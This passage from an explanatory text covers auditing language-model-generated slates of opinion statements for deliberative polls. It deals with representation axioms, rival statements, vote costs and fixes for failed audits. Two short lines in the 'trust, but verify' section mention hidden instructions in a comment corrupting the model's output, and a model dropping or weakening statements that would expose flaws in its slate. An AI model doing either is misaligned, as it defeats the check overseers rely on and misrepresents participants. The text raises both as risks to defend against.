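*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited slates of questions from 12 sessions of deliberative polls, events at which a sample of the public discusses a topic and puts questions to experts. It used the unbalanced test, with the participants' own questions as rivals. A slate's score is the size of the largest group with a complaint, divided by n/k, so a slate passes if it scores below 1.

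The questions the moderators chose failed in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst case, the largest group with a complaint averaged about 60 of 293 people, though 27 were enough for a place on the slate. This is an average over several versions of the slate, because the moderator had grouped similar questions. De and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 100 slates for each session. The average score was above 1 in three sessions, but the best slate in every session passed, with scores between 0.28 and 0.58.

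These audits didn't use real votes, though they suggest that generating many slates and auditing each one could improve results with little extra work. De and colleagues inferred how much a participant would value a question from how close its text embedding was to that of the participant's own question. They checked the embeddings on pairs of questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, not whether someone who asked one would be satisfied with the other. They also used the same scores to select the best of 100 slates and to evaluate it, which favoured that slate.

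De and colleagues leave audits of BJR to future work. Their unbalanced test can pass a slate of seven because two of its opinions are very popular, whatever a model put in the other five places. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* makes this point about plain JR.

### What the source of the rivals reveals

If an unused statement from the generated pool produces a violation that no rematching removes, the procedure failed to select a statement that would have served the group. This is a selection failure, the counterpart of selection loss in welfare. An organiser who tests only statements from the pool can't find any other kind of failure.

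A generation failure occurs when a possible statement would give a group a valid complaint, but the pool contains no such statement. To detect this failure, the organiser needs rival statements from outside the pool, such as participants' own statements or the output of an independent generator. The abortion-policy pilot tested each slate against the other's statements, which came from an independent generator.

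When an outside rival reveals a violation, either the selection step or the generator may be at fault. Suppose there are 100 voters and five places, and 24 people have a valid complaint on behalf of a participant's statement. If 20 or more people would also have a valid complaint on behalf of a pool statement, selection failed. If no pool statement gives more than 12 people a complaint, the generator missed something. Telling these cases apart requires real ratings of the pool, or at least of the statements most likely to suit the 24.

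An audit that finds no violation among the rival statements it tests can't rule out one involving a statement nobody wrote. In the earlier town with seven blocs, an audit that tests every bloc's own statement finds no violation, because each of the two blocs left out has only five members and a complaint needs seven. Together the two blocs have ten members, enough for a valid complaint in favor of their joint statement, but the audit can't detect it until somebody writes that statement.

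Voters' ratings of the slate can rule out some violations involving unwritten statements. A violation at level ℓ requires at least n/k voters who rate their matched statement below ℓ. If there are fewer, no statement, written or unwritten, can cause a violation at that level.

In the pilot by Fish and colleagues, only 16 of the 100 people in the second sample rated their matched statement from Process 1 below 5. A violation requires 20 such people, so no statement could cause one at level 5 or lower. A violation at level 6 can't be ruled out, because 46 people rated their matched statement below 6, and 20 of them might give a 6 to some unwritten statement. For this sample, the slate therefore satisfies BJR against every possible statement if we tolerate a shortfall of one level. This conclusion doesn't depend on model predictions or on testing rival statements.

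### "Trust, but verify"

Fish and colleagues propose a check of this kind for high-stakes uses, under the motto "trust, but verify". After the model produces a slate, participants vote on it alongside the statements that other participants proposed. The organiser adopts the slate only if no group has a valid complaint under BJR based on any participant's statement. Otherwise, the organiser reruns the process or uses a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people actually voted on.

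The fallback needs no language model. The organiser can run Process 1 on the list of rated statements. Instead of making a generative query, the organiser searches the list for the statement with the highest rating at rank n/k. The proof for Process 1 still works, with "every statement on the list" in place of "every possible statement". The list can include the generated statements too, since voters have already rated them.

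Whichever slate the organiser then adopts, no participant's statement in the vote can cause a violation of the axiom. The vote doesn't use the model's predictions, so this holds even if every model output is corrupt, for example because someone hid instructions to the model in a comment. A bad slate passes only if the voters' own ratings satisfy the axiom.

The organiser must not let the model choose or edit the participants' statements that go to a vote. The model could leave out a statement that would expose a flaw in its slate, or weaken that statement by editing it.

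Fish and colleagues' conclusion that the combined process does no worse than a classical one holds for the representation guarantee but not necessarily for welfare. In the town with the empty school, the library and the sale pass the audit as a slate, so the organiser would adopt them. Given the same three statements, Process 1 would pick the library and the workshops, which have an average matched rating of 4.5, compared with at most 4.0 for the library and the sale. Once the votes are in, the organiser can compute both slates and choose the one with the higher average.

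Any n/k voters who coordinate can also block a slate by giving their own statement the top rating and every statement on the slate the lowest. The fallback then gives at least one of them a statement they claim to like. That isn't unreasonable for a group of that size, but they can force this outcome even if the original slate served them well.

### What verification costs in votes

If 100 participants each write one statement, each of them has to rate the other 99 statements and the five on the slate, for a total of 10,400 ratings. Complete ballots in the Bowling Green consultation would have required around 32 million votes, but people cast just over a million.

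An organiser can collect fewer ratings by drawing the rivals at random from the participants' statements. Suppose 20 of the 100 participants think alike, and any of their statements would unite them. Ten random rivals include at least one of these statements about 90% of the time, and 30 rivals do so more than 99.9% of the time. With 30 rivals, each person rates 35 statements instead of 104. But members of a group often add details that the others reject, so fewer than 20 of the statements may unite the group.

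The organiser can save more votes by collecting ratings of the slate first. Someone who gives their matched statement the top rating can't be part of any complaint under that matching, so they don't need to rate the rivals. In the pilot, this would have excused 54 of the 100 people. The organiser would need their ratings of the rivals only to try another matching or compute the fallback slate.

In a large population, a random sample can vote in place of everyone, but the result is then probable rather than certain. For the unbalanced test with 20 rivals and seven levels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample of 400 a margin of about ten percentage points, at 95% confidence across all 120 counts. With five places, the organiser can rule out a violation by these rivals only if the largest count is below about 10% of the sample. A sample of 2,000 raises this limit to about 15%. Unless everybody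 votes, rerunning the process until a slate passes weakens the evidence, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

If voters can't rate every statement on their ballot, the organiser needs methods for elections with incomplete votes, like those of Halpern and colleagues.

### What to change when a slate fails

A failed audit identifies the people with a complaint and a statement they agree on. Comparing their real ratings with the predictions helps to find the cause:

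| What the organiser finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An outside rival causes a violation, but nothing in the pool does | The generator never wrote what the group wanted | Generate more candidates, using more varied prompts or models, and add participants' statements |
| The pool has statements on the group's view, but they are too vague for its members to rate highly | The generator wrote for people who disagree too much | Write for smaller, more cohesive groups |
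| A pool statement causes a violation after narrowly missing the required number of predicted approvers | Small prediction errors decided the outcome | Collect human ratings for close decisions |
| A pool statement causes a violation, and most predictions for the group are wrong in the same direction | The predictor misjudges this group | Recalibrate the predictor with the group's real ratings |

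For the first two problems, the people with the complaint are a suitable group to write statements for, because they have already shown that they agree on something. The organiser can give their texts to the generator and add the statements it produces to the pool.

Checking close decisions can take fairly few human ratings. If a statement needs 20 approvers, the organiser might collect ratings only for candidates with 15 to 25 predicted approvers, and only from voters whose predicted rating is within one level of the required one. Ten such candidates with 30 such voters each would require 300 ratings. This doesn't help if the predictor is confidently wrong about a group, because the group's members won't be among the close cases.

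Recalibration works best when the error is consistent. If the predictor overrates one community's approval of every statement by two levels, subtracting two levels corrects most of the error. This kind of adjustment doesn't help when the predictor gives the community middling ratings for every statement.

A correction can also become outdated if participants discuss the topic before they vote. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave people and simulated respondents the same balanced briefing and compared how their answers changed. On questions about outgroups, people's views became more moderate, while the views simulated by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, moved in the opposite direction. The ratings used for recalibration should therefore be collected after the discussion.

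Publishing the rival, the level and the anonymised ratings behind a violation lets anyone check the complaint. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues for a similar principle in a system that selects arguments for deliberative polls. People who dispute a slate there can point to a public label they think is wrong, without reasoning about a model's internals.

After making changes, the organiser should test the new slate against statements from participants that played no part in the repair. A slate that passes against the old rival statements satisfies BJR with respect to them, but it may pass only because the organiser added those statements to the pool. The organiser needs new rival statements to tell whether the generator has become better at finding what other groups want.
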